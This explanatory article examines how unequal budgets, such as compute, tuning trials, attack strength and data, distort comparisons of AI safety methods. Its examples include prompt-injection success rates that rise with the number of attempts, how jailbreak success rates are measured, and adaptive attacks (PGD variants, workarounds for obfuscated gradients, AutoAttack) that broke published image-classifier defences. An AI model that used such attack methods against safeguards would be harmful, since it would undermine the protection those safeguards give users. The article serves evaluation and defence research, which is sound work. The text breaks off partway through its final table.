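# Unequal Budgets in Comparisons of AI Safety Methods

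## What is a budget, and when is a comparison unequal?

AI safety research produces methods for making AI systems harder to misuse, better behaved or easier to inspect. Most papers that propose such a method compare it with a baseline, meaning an existing or simpler method, by running both on the same test and reporting which scores higher. The comparison is unequal if the two methods had different budgets, meaning different amounts of some resource such as computing power, practice runs or the researchers' own time. A higher score may then come from the better method or from the larger budget, and the scores alone cannot show which.

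A budget is any resource that a method may use in an experiment. A matched comparison holds a named budget equal for every method. Naming the budget matters because two methods can have equal budgets of one kind and very unequal budgets of another. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) says every algorithm should get "a comparable opportunity to perform well", which is a looser requirement than identical settings.

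Methods given the same nominal budget may still use different amounts. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) gave the same time limit to three systems that build machine-learning models automatically. Two of them stopped at the limit. The third, the authors' own, checked the limit only before starting another round of work, so a round already under way could run past it. The paper notes that printing the time each system actually took next to its nominal limit is enough to expose the problem.

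### What a safety evaluation measures

A defence is anything meant to stop a model from complying with harmful requests, such as extra training, a filter on incoming text, or a second model that reads the answers. To evaluate one, researchers take a list of harmful requests, often one or two hundred, and run attacks meant to make the model comply. A judge, usually another language model, decides which attacks worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the attack succeeds. *SoK* (2026), a survey of this kind of attack, scores a defence by the relative drop in ASR, so a fall from 40% to 10% counts as 75%. It also considers how much computation the defence uses and how much of the model's normal usefulness remains.

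The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps that start before the attack and continue after it. The developer first states what the safeguard must prevent and, preferably, which attackers it must withstand. After gathering evidence, the developer decides whether it is sufficient. The first step implies a budget, because withstanding a casual attacker with ten tries is a different requirement from withstanding a funded team.

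Preference training starts from a language model and a collection of answer pairs in which a person or another model has marked the better answer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its classic algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains the model against a separate reward model that has learned to predict the preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. To compare two such algorithms, researchers train copies of the same starting model and average each copy's scores over a set of benchmarks. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO with a simpler relative called SimPO, using the same data and starting model for both. DPO averaged 63.4 over eleven tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills, and SimPO averaged 62.4. When the gap is only about a point,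 other differences between the training runs matter a good deal.

Interpretability methods are meant to show what a model computes internally. A model's layers pass long lists of numbers, called activations, to one another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers measure how closely the rewritten activations match the originals and test whether the features are useful, for example for detecting that a text is about weapons. This evaluation is the hardest of the three to make precise, because nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

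### The kinds of budget

Training compute is the most familiar kind of budget, usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation that running a model takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training adds a backward pass, which takes about four more, so training a model of 8 billion parameters takes roughly 48 billion FLOPs per token. Some algorithms need more compute than others. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, advises choosing PPO only when four to eight times as much training compute is available. A test that gives PPO and DPO the same preference pairs therefore matches their data but not their compute.

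Compute at answer time is the compute a trained model uses to answer a question. The model can write one answer, write fifty and pick one, or criticise and revise its first attempt, which is known as self-correction. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that two well-known self-correction methods performed worse than plain repeated sampling when each used the same number of tokens.

A budget can also be measured in tuning trials. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate, and a tuning trial is one training run that tests one combination of these settings. The search grid for SimPO in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* had two dataset sizes, four learning rates and four pairs of algorithm-specific settings, for a total of 32 combinations. If a competing method is run only once, at its default settings, the comparison is unequal because the best of 32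 results tends to look better than a single result by chance alone.

Researchers' effort overlaps with tuning, but there is no count of it. A team may spend half a year on the code for its own method and an afternoon getting the baseline to run. Bista cites findings that small implementation details account for a substantial part of the apparent gains among PPO-type algorithms. Attacks also take effort, since somebody has to study the particular defence under test to design an adaptive attack against it. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), most evaluations skip this work and use a fixed list of attack strings or a computationally weak search not adapted to the defence.

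Attack strength is the budget on which a defence's score depends most directly, and the simplest measure of it is the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions inside material that the model reads during a task:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
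| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1 is the most robust of the three in every column. A reader who compared its 15-attempt figure with the one-attempt figure for either of the others would wrongly conclude that it is less robust.

Researchers disagree about the right unit for attack strength. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, count target calls, meaning responses generated by the model under attack. Outsiders can count these calls but don't know how many FLOPs a commercial model uses, and providers limit and monitor repeated calls. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs because attempts differ so much in the computation they need. One step of the gradient-based attack in their experiments tests 128 candidate strings on the target model, while a template attack wraps the request in ready-made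 text and sends it. A comparison that matches attacks in one unit can therefore leave them far from equal in the other. Target calls suit an attacker who uses a commercial interface and runs short of calls, while FLOPs suit one who has a private copy of the model and runs short of hardware.

The next two kinds are budgets in a wider sense. They limit something other than money or time, and a method scores better when the limit is loosened. For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the limit is sparsity, measured by L0, the average number of features active on one input. An SAE that may use 100 features per input can reproduce the activations more closely than one that may use 20, but it is harder for a person to interpret.

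In preference training the corresponding limit is distance from the starting model. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved. As *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) sets out, DPO derives from the goal of maximizing

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model),

where β sets the price of moving away. Suppose one algorithm runs with β at 0.01 and its rival at 0.1. The first can collect more reward simply because it may wander further, perhaps into answers that the reward model likes and people do not. Copying the same β across does not always fix this. SimPO has a setting with the same name, but its formula contains no starting model at all, so the number means something else there.

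The last kind of budget is data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports, from experiments by Ivison and colleagues, that better preference data brought an improvement of 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO brought one of 2.5%. If a new algorithm is tested on new data against an old algorithm on old data, most of its lead could come from the data. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of whether general-purpose models can replace specialised ones, distinguishes the data regime, the compute, and the information available to each model, which are easy to confuse. Two training sets can be the same size even though only one contains material close to the test.

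### Cost-performance curves

Suppose that researchers test two invented methods, A and B, at two sizes of some budget, with these scores:

| Budget | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 65 | B leads by 5 |
| 8 | 70 | 68 | A leads by 2 |

A paper that compares A at budget 8 with B at budget 1 would report scores of 70 and 65, a 5-point lead for A that appears in neither row of the table. If both methods had budget 8, B would gain 3 points and A's lead would shrink to 2. If both had budget 1, A would lose 10 points and trail by 5. The 5-point lead can therefore be split into 3 points for budget and 2 for method, or into 10 for budget and −5 for method. Both splits are correct, so there is no single true share of the lead that belongs to the method. A paper that compared B at budget 8 with A at budget 1 could also claim an 8-point lead for B.

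The solution is to plot each method's score against its budget, which gives a cost-performance curve. A's curve starts low and climbs steeply, while B's starts higher and is nearly flat, and the two cross at some budget. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) defines one algorithm as dominating another if it wins at every budget, and two algorithms as crossing if each wins at some budget. Two points per method are not enough to locate the crossing. A and B meet at a budget of about 4.4 if each method's score rises by a constant amount with every doubling of the budget, but at 6 if the scores rise in a straight line.

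The effect of matching depends on the budget at which the methods are matched. Matching at budget 8 shrinks A's reported lead from 5 points to 2. Matching at the crossing erases the lead, and matching at budget 1 produces a reversal, a change in which method ranks higher. In this example, which method is better depends on the budget.

Matching the budgets can also leave the result unchanged. Had B scored 65 at both budgets, A would still have led by 5 at budget 8, and the unequal comparison would have been right by luck. An unequal comparison is therefore weak evidence for its conclusion, but it isn't evidence against it. A few comparisons are also unequal for good reasons. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a way of training models on problems with automatically checkable answers. They found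 that several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared under matched conditions, including equal numbers of sampled answers, but they still judge the training effective.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) recommends plotting scores over a large shared range of answer-time compute and comparing models at matched budgets within it. The paper studied model capabilities, not safety methods, but its reasons also apply to safety methods. Newer models usually pulled ahead at large budgets, so a test at one small budget understated their capabilities. The paper also warns that a curve may flatten because the test imposed a time limit or a cap on turns, which is easy to mistake for a method reaching its ceiling.

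### Why the error matters for safety

Unequal comparisons occur throughout machine learning, and often they do little damage. If one leads someone to adopt a slightly worse image classifier, the classifier's mistakes show up in use. A bad defence is harder to notice because ordinary users do not attack it. It can look sound for months, and the first sign of trouble may be a successful attack.

A claim that a model is robust is also a claim about the attacker's budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately, and the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If a test allows ten attempts, both models have an ASR of 100%, but if it allows only one, the second model's ASR is zero. Traditional computer security avoids this problem by rating a system by its work factor, the computational effort an adversary needs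 to break it. Language-model defences seldom come with such a figure, and an attacker can make more attempts than the test allowed. If a defence lets through 1% of attempts, and attempts are independent, an attacker with 15 tries succeeds at least once about 14% of the time, and one with 100 tries about 63% of the time.

Anthropic notes that a single malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes, so repeated attempts take little effort. It also notes that they raise the chance of detection, so an unlimited attacker is the wrong standard too. In its card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". If a defence wins a comparison only because the attack was too weak, a developer may install it, perhaps in place of a better one, and relax other precautions.

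Unequal comparisons can also misdirect research. Researchers tend to build on the method that won, so a sound method that lost to a bigger budget gets less work, and people have fewer chances to notice the mistake. Whole lines of inquiry can be neglected in the same way. If better preference data really does bring about three times the gain of a better algorithm, then years of comparing algorithms have gone into the smaller effect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* draws roughly that conclusion, suggesting that the field "may be optimizing the wrong variable". The figures come from one set of experiments and may not hold elsewhere, but a comparison that varied data and algorithm together could not have separated their effects.

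## How can extra tuning alone make a method look better?

Researchers who propose a method usually publish one score for it and one for the baseline. Each score may be the best of dozens of tuning trials, and the best score from many trials tends to be higher than the best from a few. A method that gets more trials can therefore score higher without being any better.

Extra trials can raise a method's best score through better settings or through luck. A model trained at a better learning rate really is a better model, but a gain from luck, for example in the network's random starting weights, goes away when someone trains the model again. In both cases the lead came from the extra trials, and the other method might have gained as much from them.

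### The expected best of n trials

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to estimate the expected best of n trials from the trials that a team has already run. Call the score of a single trial V. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n of them are at most v, which for independent trials has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Likewise, the best is below v with probability P(V < v)ⁿ. The difference is the probability that the best equals v exactly, so

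expected best of n = sum over observed scores v of v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

where P(V ≤ v) is the share of the observed trials that scored v or less.

Suppose that three trials scored 60, 62 and 64. The shares of trials scoring at or below these values are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For n = 2, the squared shares are 1/9, 4/9 and 1, and the increases from each square to the next, starting from zero, give the three scores weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. The expected best of two trials is 62.9, while the expected score of one trial is the plain average, 62.

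Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average. The weights in the example allow the same trial to be drawn twice, which adds nothing to the search. Their corrected formula averages only over sets of different trials. In the example, the three pairs of different trials have maxima of 62, 64 and 64, which average 63.3. In their simulations with 25 trials per model, the original formula ranked the worse of two text classifiers first when n was between 20 and 25.

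Having too few trials is a bigger problem than the choice of formula. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took two samples of 25 trials for the same pair of classifiers. The second classifier overtook the first after 13 or 20 trials in one sample, depending on the formula, but never did in the other.

The formula can also show that the better method depends on the tuning budget. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a convolutional neural network on a task of sorting sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected best result for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the neural network did for larger budgets. Readers could seldom have noticed such a reversal at the time, since only 10% of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference gave the number of trials.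 Partly for this reason, Dodge and colleagues want authors to publish the whole curve of expected best results.

### Twelve trials against forty-eight

Suppose two methods are equally good, so that the score of a trial of either one is normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2 points. A team runs 12 trials of the first method and 48 of the second (grids of both sizes occur in preference training).

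| Trials | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 62.1 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 63.3 |
| 48 | 2.23 | 64.5 |

On average the second method appears about 1.2 points better, a larger gap than the one-point difference between DPO and SimPO in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. It also has an 80% chance of coming out ahead, because the team ran 48 of its 60 trials on that method and each trial is equally likely to be the best.

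The gain from extra trials shrinks quickly. Going from 12 trials to 48 adds 1.2 points, but adding another 1.2 would take about 260 trials. A difference of a few trials therefore matters most when one method had very few, as when a team tunes its own method and runs the baseline once at default settings. In this example, the second method would lead a baseline with a single trial by 4.5 points.

### What the calculation assumes

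The example assumes independent trials, but trials on a grid usually are not independent. Suppose the 48 trials combine 12 learning rates with four values of a setting that has no effect on the score. The 48 trials then produce only 12 different scores, each four times. If those 12 scores behave like independent draws, the expected best score is the same as for 12 trials, and the lead of 1.2 points disappears.

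Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, compared grid search with drawing each combination at random from the same ranges. Random search found neural networks that were as good or better in a small fraction of the computing time. They explained that most hyperparameters matter little, so a grid spends many of its trials repeating the same few values of the settings that do matter, while a random search can try a new value each time. Two teams that each report 48 trials may therefore have tried quite different numbers of values for the important settings.

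Milder correlation between trials reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. If each pair of a method's trials has a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain from taking the best trial is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71. The second method's average lead then drops from 1.2 points to about 0.85.

The other main assumption is that all trials come from the same distribution. That distribution depends on the ranges a team searches, and Lourie and colleagues point out that any model tunes faster in a small enough search space. A team that knows its method well may pick a narrow range around good values, and 12 trials there may find better settings than 48 spread over a wide range. Adaptive search breaks both assumptions, since earlier results determine where later trials go. The example uses a normal distribution only for convenience. If scores instead bunch up below a ceiling, extra trials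 add little once a few have come close to it.

### Language models and image generators in 2017

Two studies from 2017 gave competing methods comparable tuning and found that published rankings changed. Researchers have since largely replaced the technology in both studies, but the experiments still show the problem clearly.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared three designs for networks that predict the next word of a text. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) dated from 1997. The recurrent highway network (RHN) and a design found by automated architecture search (NAS) were newer and had better published results. Melis and colleagues matched the number of parameters and ran an automatic tuner on each design until its results stopped improving, which took about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The scores below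 are perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the text, so lower is better.

| Design | Earlier published result, 24 to 28 million parameters | Result of Melis and colleagues, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Its lead over NAS is less secure than it looks, because Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM at three depths and NAS at only one. With a single layer each, the two scored 59.5 and 59.7, a gap much smaller than the 1.0 they consider the smallest reliable difference. On a second collection, Wikitext-2, the single-layer LSTM clearly beat NAS, by 65.9 to 69.8. On a third, the LSTM and the RHN nearly tied. The experiments are strong evidence that the newer designs were no better than the LSTM, but weaker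 evidence that the LSTM was best.

Melis and colleagues also checked how much of the improvement was luck by retraining the best models with new random starting values. The chosen runs were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun, or roughly 0.4 points of perplexity on the Penn Treebank. The LSTM had improved by more than 10 points, so nearly all of its gain was real and came from better settings and better ways of preventing overfitting.

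In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network, itself trained to detect generated images, mistakes for real ones. They gave every variant the same architecture and 100 random tuning trials on each of four image collections, then retrained the best version of each variant 50 times with different random starting values. They scored the results by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the generated images differ statistically from real ones. Lower scores are better.

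No variant won on every collection of images. On pictures of faces, WGAN GP scored 30.0 and the older non-saturating GAN scored 55.0, where lower is better, but on handwritten digits WGAN GP scored 20.3 and the older one 6.8. Lucic and colleagues plotted the best score against the number of trials and found that a variant that did worse at equal budgets could beat a better one if it had enough extra trials. They concluded that no variant they tested consistently beat the non-saturating GAN. That slightly overstates the result, because another variant, WGAN, had a better average score on all four collections, although by only 0.1 on the digits. Equal tuning removed the clear overall winner here, but large differences remained on particular collections.

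Giving each method the same number of trials can still favour one of them. Good settings are easier to find in 100 trials for a variant with two hyperparameters than for one with six. Lucic and colleagues accept this advantage as fair because people who use these methods face the same difficulty when tuning them.

### Choosing on the test set

Researchers normally split their data three ways. They train on one part, choose among the trials on a second part (the validation set), and score the chosen model once on a third (the test set). Unequal tuning can mislead even if everyone follows this procedure, because each test score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's performance, but one model came from a longer search.

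Choosing among trials on the test set is a different error that makes the score itself too high. Researchers pick a model partly because it was lucky on those test items, and that luck does not carry over to new data. This can happen even when they test only one method. If every method has the same number of trials scored on the test set, the inflation may be similar for all of them and the ranking may stay the same. Lucic and colleagues picked their best models by comparing generated images with test images, but they did so for every variant. When one method has more trials scored on the test set than another, the inflation favours that method, on top of any gain from the longer search.

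Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found this error throughout the field of metric learning. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search and face recognition. Most papers used a training set and a test set but no validation set. Many authors measured test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value.

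The comparisons were also unequal because researchers start from a network that already recognises objects, and some of these networks are better than others. Before any metric learning, ResNet50, a common starting network, found a correct match first for 48.7% of images in a collection of bird photographs, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. A widely cited 2017 paper claimed a large gain over methods that had used GoogleNet, but it used ResNet50, which started 7.6 percentage points ahead on the bird photographs.

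Musgrave and colleagues gave all methods the same starting network and image processing. They tuned each method with an adaptive search and cross-validation, in which parts of the training data take turns as the validation set. Most methods then performed about equally well, although papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. Because the study corrected the network, the tuning and the use of the test set together, it doesn't show how much each contributed to the apparent progress.

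### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Unequal tuning still produces inflated claims in language-model research. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, and AdamW has long been the standard one. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed how weak the AdamW baselines in such papers could be. In a widely copied training recipe, changing only AdamW's learning rate made a small model train up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers.

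Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten rivals. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, keeping a change if it lowered the model's error by more than a small threshold, and stopped when no single change did so. Like Melis and colleagues, they gave every method the same stopping rule rather than the same number of trials. This makes sense for comparing methods at their full potential, but a fixed number of trials suits someone who can run only that many. They measured each rival's speed by estimating how much data AdamW would need to reach the same error, then dividing that by the amount the rival had used.

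No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW, and for models of 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Weak baselines mainly explain the drop from claimed speedups of 2 times to measured ones of at most 1.4. The further drop to 1.1 came with larger models, under the same tuning procedure. Even after tuning, optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix consistently beat those that treat each weight separately on the smaller models. The developers of one such matrix optimizer, Soap, had tuned their AdamW baseline independently, and their claim of 1.4 was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

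Using the same settings for every optimizer would not have been a fair alternative. Weight decay, a hyperparameter that pulls weights towards zero, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion. Even careful tuning does not settle every ranking. In a parallel benchmark, Semenov and colleagues found two other optimizers ahead of Muon, one of the strongest in this study. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to the smaller batches of text that Semenov's team used for each training step.

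The AutoML study *Winning by Peeking* is unusual because its authors audited their own system's false win and measured the two errors behind it. The system, Orcetra, is a simple program that tries many machine-learning models on a dataset and keeps the best. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds, it beat two established systems, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 57.1% of 513 datasets. But Orcetra could overrun its limit, and it took a median of 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. It also scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score, while the other two systems chose their models using training data.

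The authors repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. This time Orcetra made its choices on a validation set, an outside process enforced the deadline, and each system got an equal share of the processors. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, while FLAML won 28.0% and AutoGluon 27.3%. Orcetra's remaining lead over either system was small enough to be due to chance.

They scored the same searches under both selection rules on 104 datasets to isolate the effect of the test set. Choosing on the test set raised Orcetra's share of wins by 4.8 percentage points. The average advantage in accuracy was only 0.27 points even after 80 candidates, about a fifth of what a formula for independent errors had predicted. All candidates were scored on the same test items, so they shared much of their luck, and that shared luck could not help one beat another. Even this small advantage could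 decide many comparisons, because Orcetra's median lead on classification datasets had been just 0.10 points.

The authors attribute most of the remaining fall to unequal compute, but they did not measure that effect separately, and one of their results fits this explanation poorly. In an earlier test with a 30-second limit, Orcetra and FLAML used nearly the same median time, and Orcetra still won on 78.4% of the datasets.

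## Why did many image-classifier defences fail when attacked harder?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Colour changes too faint for a person to notice can make an ordinary image classifier label a photograph of a cat as a truck. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of papers on this weakness at more than 3,000. Many of those papers proposed defences, and many of the defences later failed.

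The usual score for a defence is its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a set limit. Nobody can check every permitted alteration for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have succeeded on some of those images. In the tuning examples, a method gained from a longer search for its own settings, whereas a defence gains from a shorter search by the attacker. The researchers who proposed the defence usually run that search themselves.

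### The projected gradient attack

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It assumes that the attacker has a full copy of the classifier, and it uses a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. For each image it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
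3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now too far from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, each round computes

new image = clip(current image + α × sign(gradient of the loss)),

where α is the step size and "clip" keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, about 3% of the range.

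The attack has four budgets: the perturbation size ε, the number of steps, the number of restarts from new random points, and the effort spent on adapting the attack to the defence. Most comparisons hold ε equal because it is part of the defence's claim. The steps and restarts determine the compute, so 10 steps with 5 restarts take 50 gradient computations per image.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, show how much these budgets can matter. One defence they tested combines several networks trained to make diverse predictions. Its authors had reported 48% robust accuracy at ε = 0.01, using ten steps of one tenth of ε each. With steps that small, a pixel value that starts at its original level can reach the limit only if all ten steps go the same way. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack in stages:

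| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| Different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Different attack, repeated | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference. A plot of accuracy against steps would have levelled off at 10%, which a reader could easily have mistaken for the true robustness. A different attack, which started from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and worked back towards the original, eventually found adversarial examples for all the images that PGD had missed.

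An unsuitable loss can weaken an attack more than a shortage of steps. PGD normally uses cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. When p is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing which class it predicts for any image.

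Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a loss that avoids the problem:

(highest wrong score − correct score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score).

The constant cancels out in the new loss. One defence they tested classified 93.5% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 89.5% against their version of PGD with cross-entropy and 0.5% with the new loss. The attack with the new loss also had five restarts, but these could hardly explain a gap of 89 points.

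### Custom attacks on published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven appeared robust because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless. Athalye and colleagues replaced steps that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations when computing the gradient, and averaged the gradient over many random draws when a defence was random. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, although one of the seven was intended as a detection method rather than a defence.

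The two defences that held up used adversarial training, which runs an attack during training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly. A third paper combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. It reported 80% robust accuracy, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% at the same perturbation size, so a lead of more than 30 points became a deficit of 17. Athalye and colleagues blame the weak attack used in training, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one.

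Some of the original evaluations also used too little compute. The original test of one randomised defence used a single gradient step. Another team dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", and Athalye and colleagues then reduced that defence's accuracy under attack from 32.8% to zero. They consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's compute artificially, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. This view is compatible with rating a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it, because that effort protects the system only when it is more than the attacker can manage.

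By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues picked 13 defences from three leading conferences, 12 for images and one for speech recognition, and got past every one. The original researchers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. One team reported nearly 40% accuracy against perturbations of ε = 0.5, which are large enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can then get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes, so the team's attack must have been failing. At the usual perturbation size, Tramèr and colleagues cut this defence's accuracy from 57% to below 5%.

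Not every defence's accuracy fell to zero under stronger attacks. One defence, which blends each input with other images, dropped from about 57% to 43.9%. The same network had 42.5% without the defence, so almost all of the robustness came from the network, which had already undergone a form of adversarial training.

Running an attack for more steps was not always enough to break a defence. A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network, which makes the loss jump with tiny changes to the input. PGD made no steady progress against it, even with 400 steps instead of the original 40. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each of 100 steps, and robust accuracy fell from 50% to 0.16%. This took about two million gradient computations per image, but the same number of ordinary PGD steps would probably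 have achieved little.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and left out near-duplicates, so the failure of all 13 is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. But they chose the defences before knowing the results. The nine defences from 2018 are closer to a full count, though for only one conference.

### AutoAttack

Custom attacks take skill and time, and two teams may attack the same defence with very different success. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks, and a defence gets credit for an image only if it withstands all of them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting at 2ε and halving it when too few recent steps have raised the loss. One uses cross-entropy and the other uses a variant of the new loss. The third attack searches for the smallest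 change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight, while a typical model lost about 4 points. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its published figure came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

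The drops in accuracy changed the ranking of the defences. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, the defences by Zhang and Xu, by Wang and Zhang, and by Carmon and colleagues had the highest published accuracy under attack. Carmon and colleagues had added unlabelled images to adversarial training. The table compares these three defences with the plain adversarial training of Madry and colleagues.

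| Defence | Published robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Plain adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% |

The two defences with the best published results ended up below the plain baseline. The third kept its lead over the baseline, at 15.5 points both times.

The defences failed mostly because the later attacks were better designed, not because they used more compute. Croce and Hein estimate that AutoAttack uses about as much compute as the original evaluations did on average. It is more effective because it uses better losses, adjusts its step size and tries different kinds of attack. Matching only the number of gradient computations could therefore have left the old ranking unchanged.

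### Training settings and false improvements

Defences can also have unequal training budgets, and testing with a stronger attack does not correct this. Several later papers claimed that their algorithms improved on plain adversarial training. The best known of these algorithms was TRADES, which changes the training objective to balance accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy on altered ones.

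Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that models become less robust if adversarial training goes on too long. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy reached 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate but fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The published TRADES model had been stopped early, while the usual baseline was weakened by training to the end. When Rice and colleagues also stopped plain adversarial training early, using the same network design and 20-step attack, it scored 57.7%, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES.

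Rice and colleagues had picked the stopping point using test images, which can inflate a score. When they repeated the experiment on a smaller network with 1,000 separate validation images, they got 53.1% instead of 53.3%, so the inflation was negligible.

However, another unequal setting contributed to the tie with TRADES. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the training settings of 21 published methods and found little consistency. Training ranged from 30 to 300 passes through the data, and the methods used three different values for weight decay. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training from 49.5% to 56.6% under a 10-step PGD attack, and from 46.4% to 52.2% under AutoAttack. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 86%, so a team tracking only that number would have missed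 the effect.

TRADES had used a weight decay of 0.0002, and Rice and colleagues had used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues trained both algorithms at both values, choosing the best stopping point each time. These are the results under AutoAttack for one network design:

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
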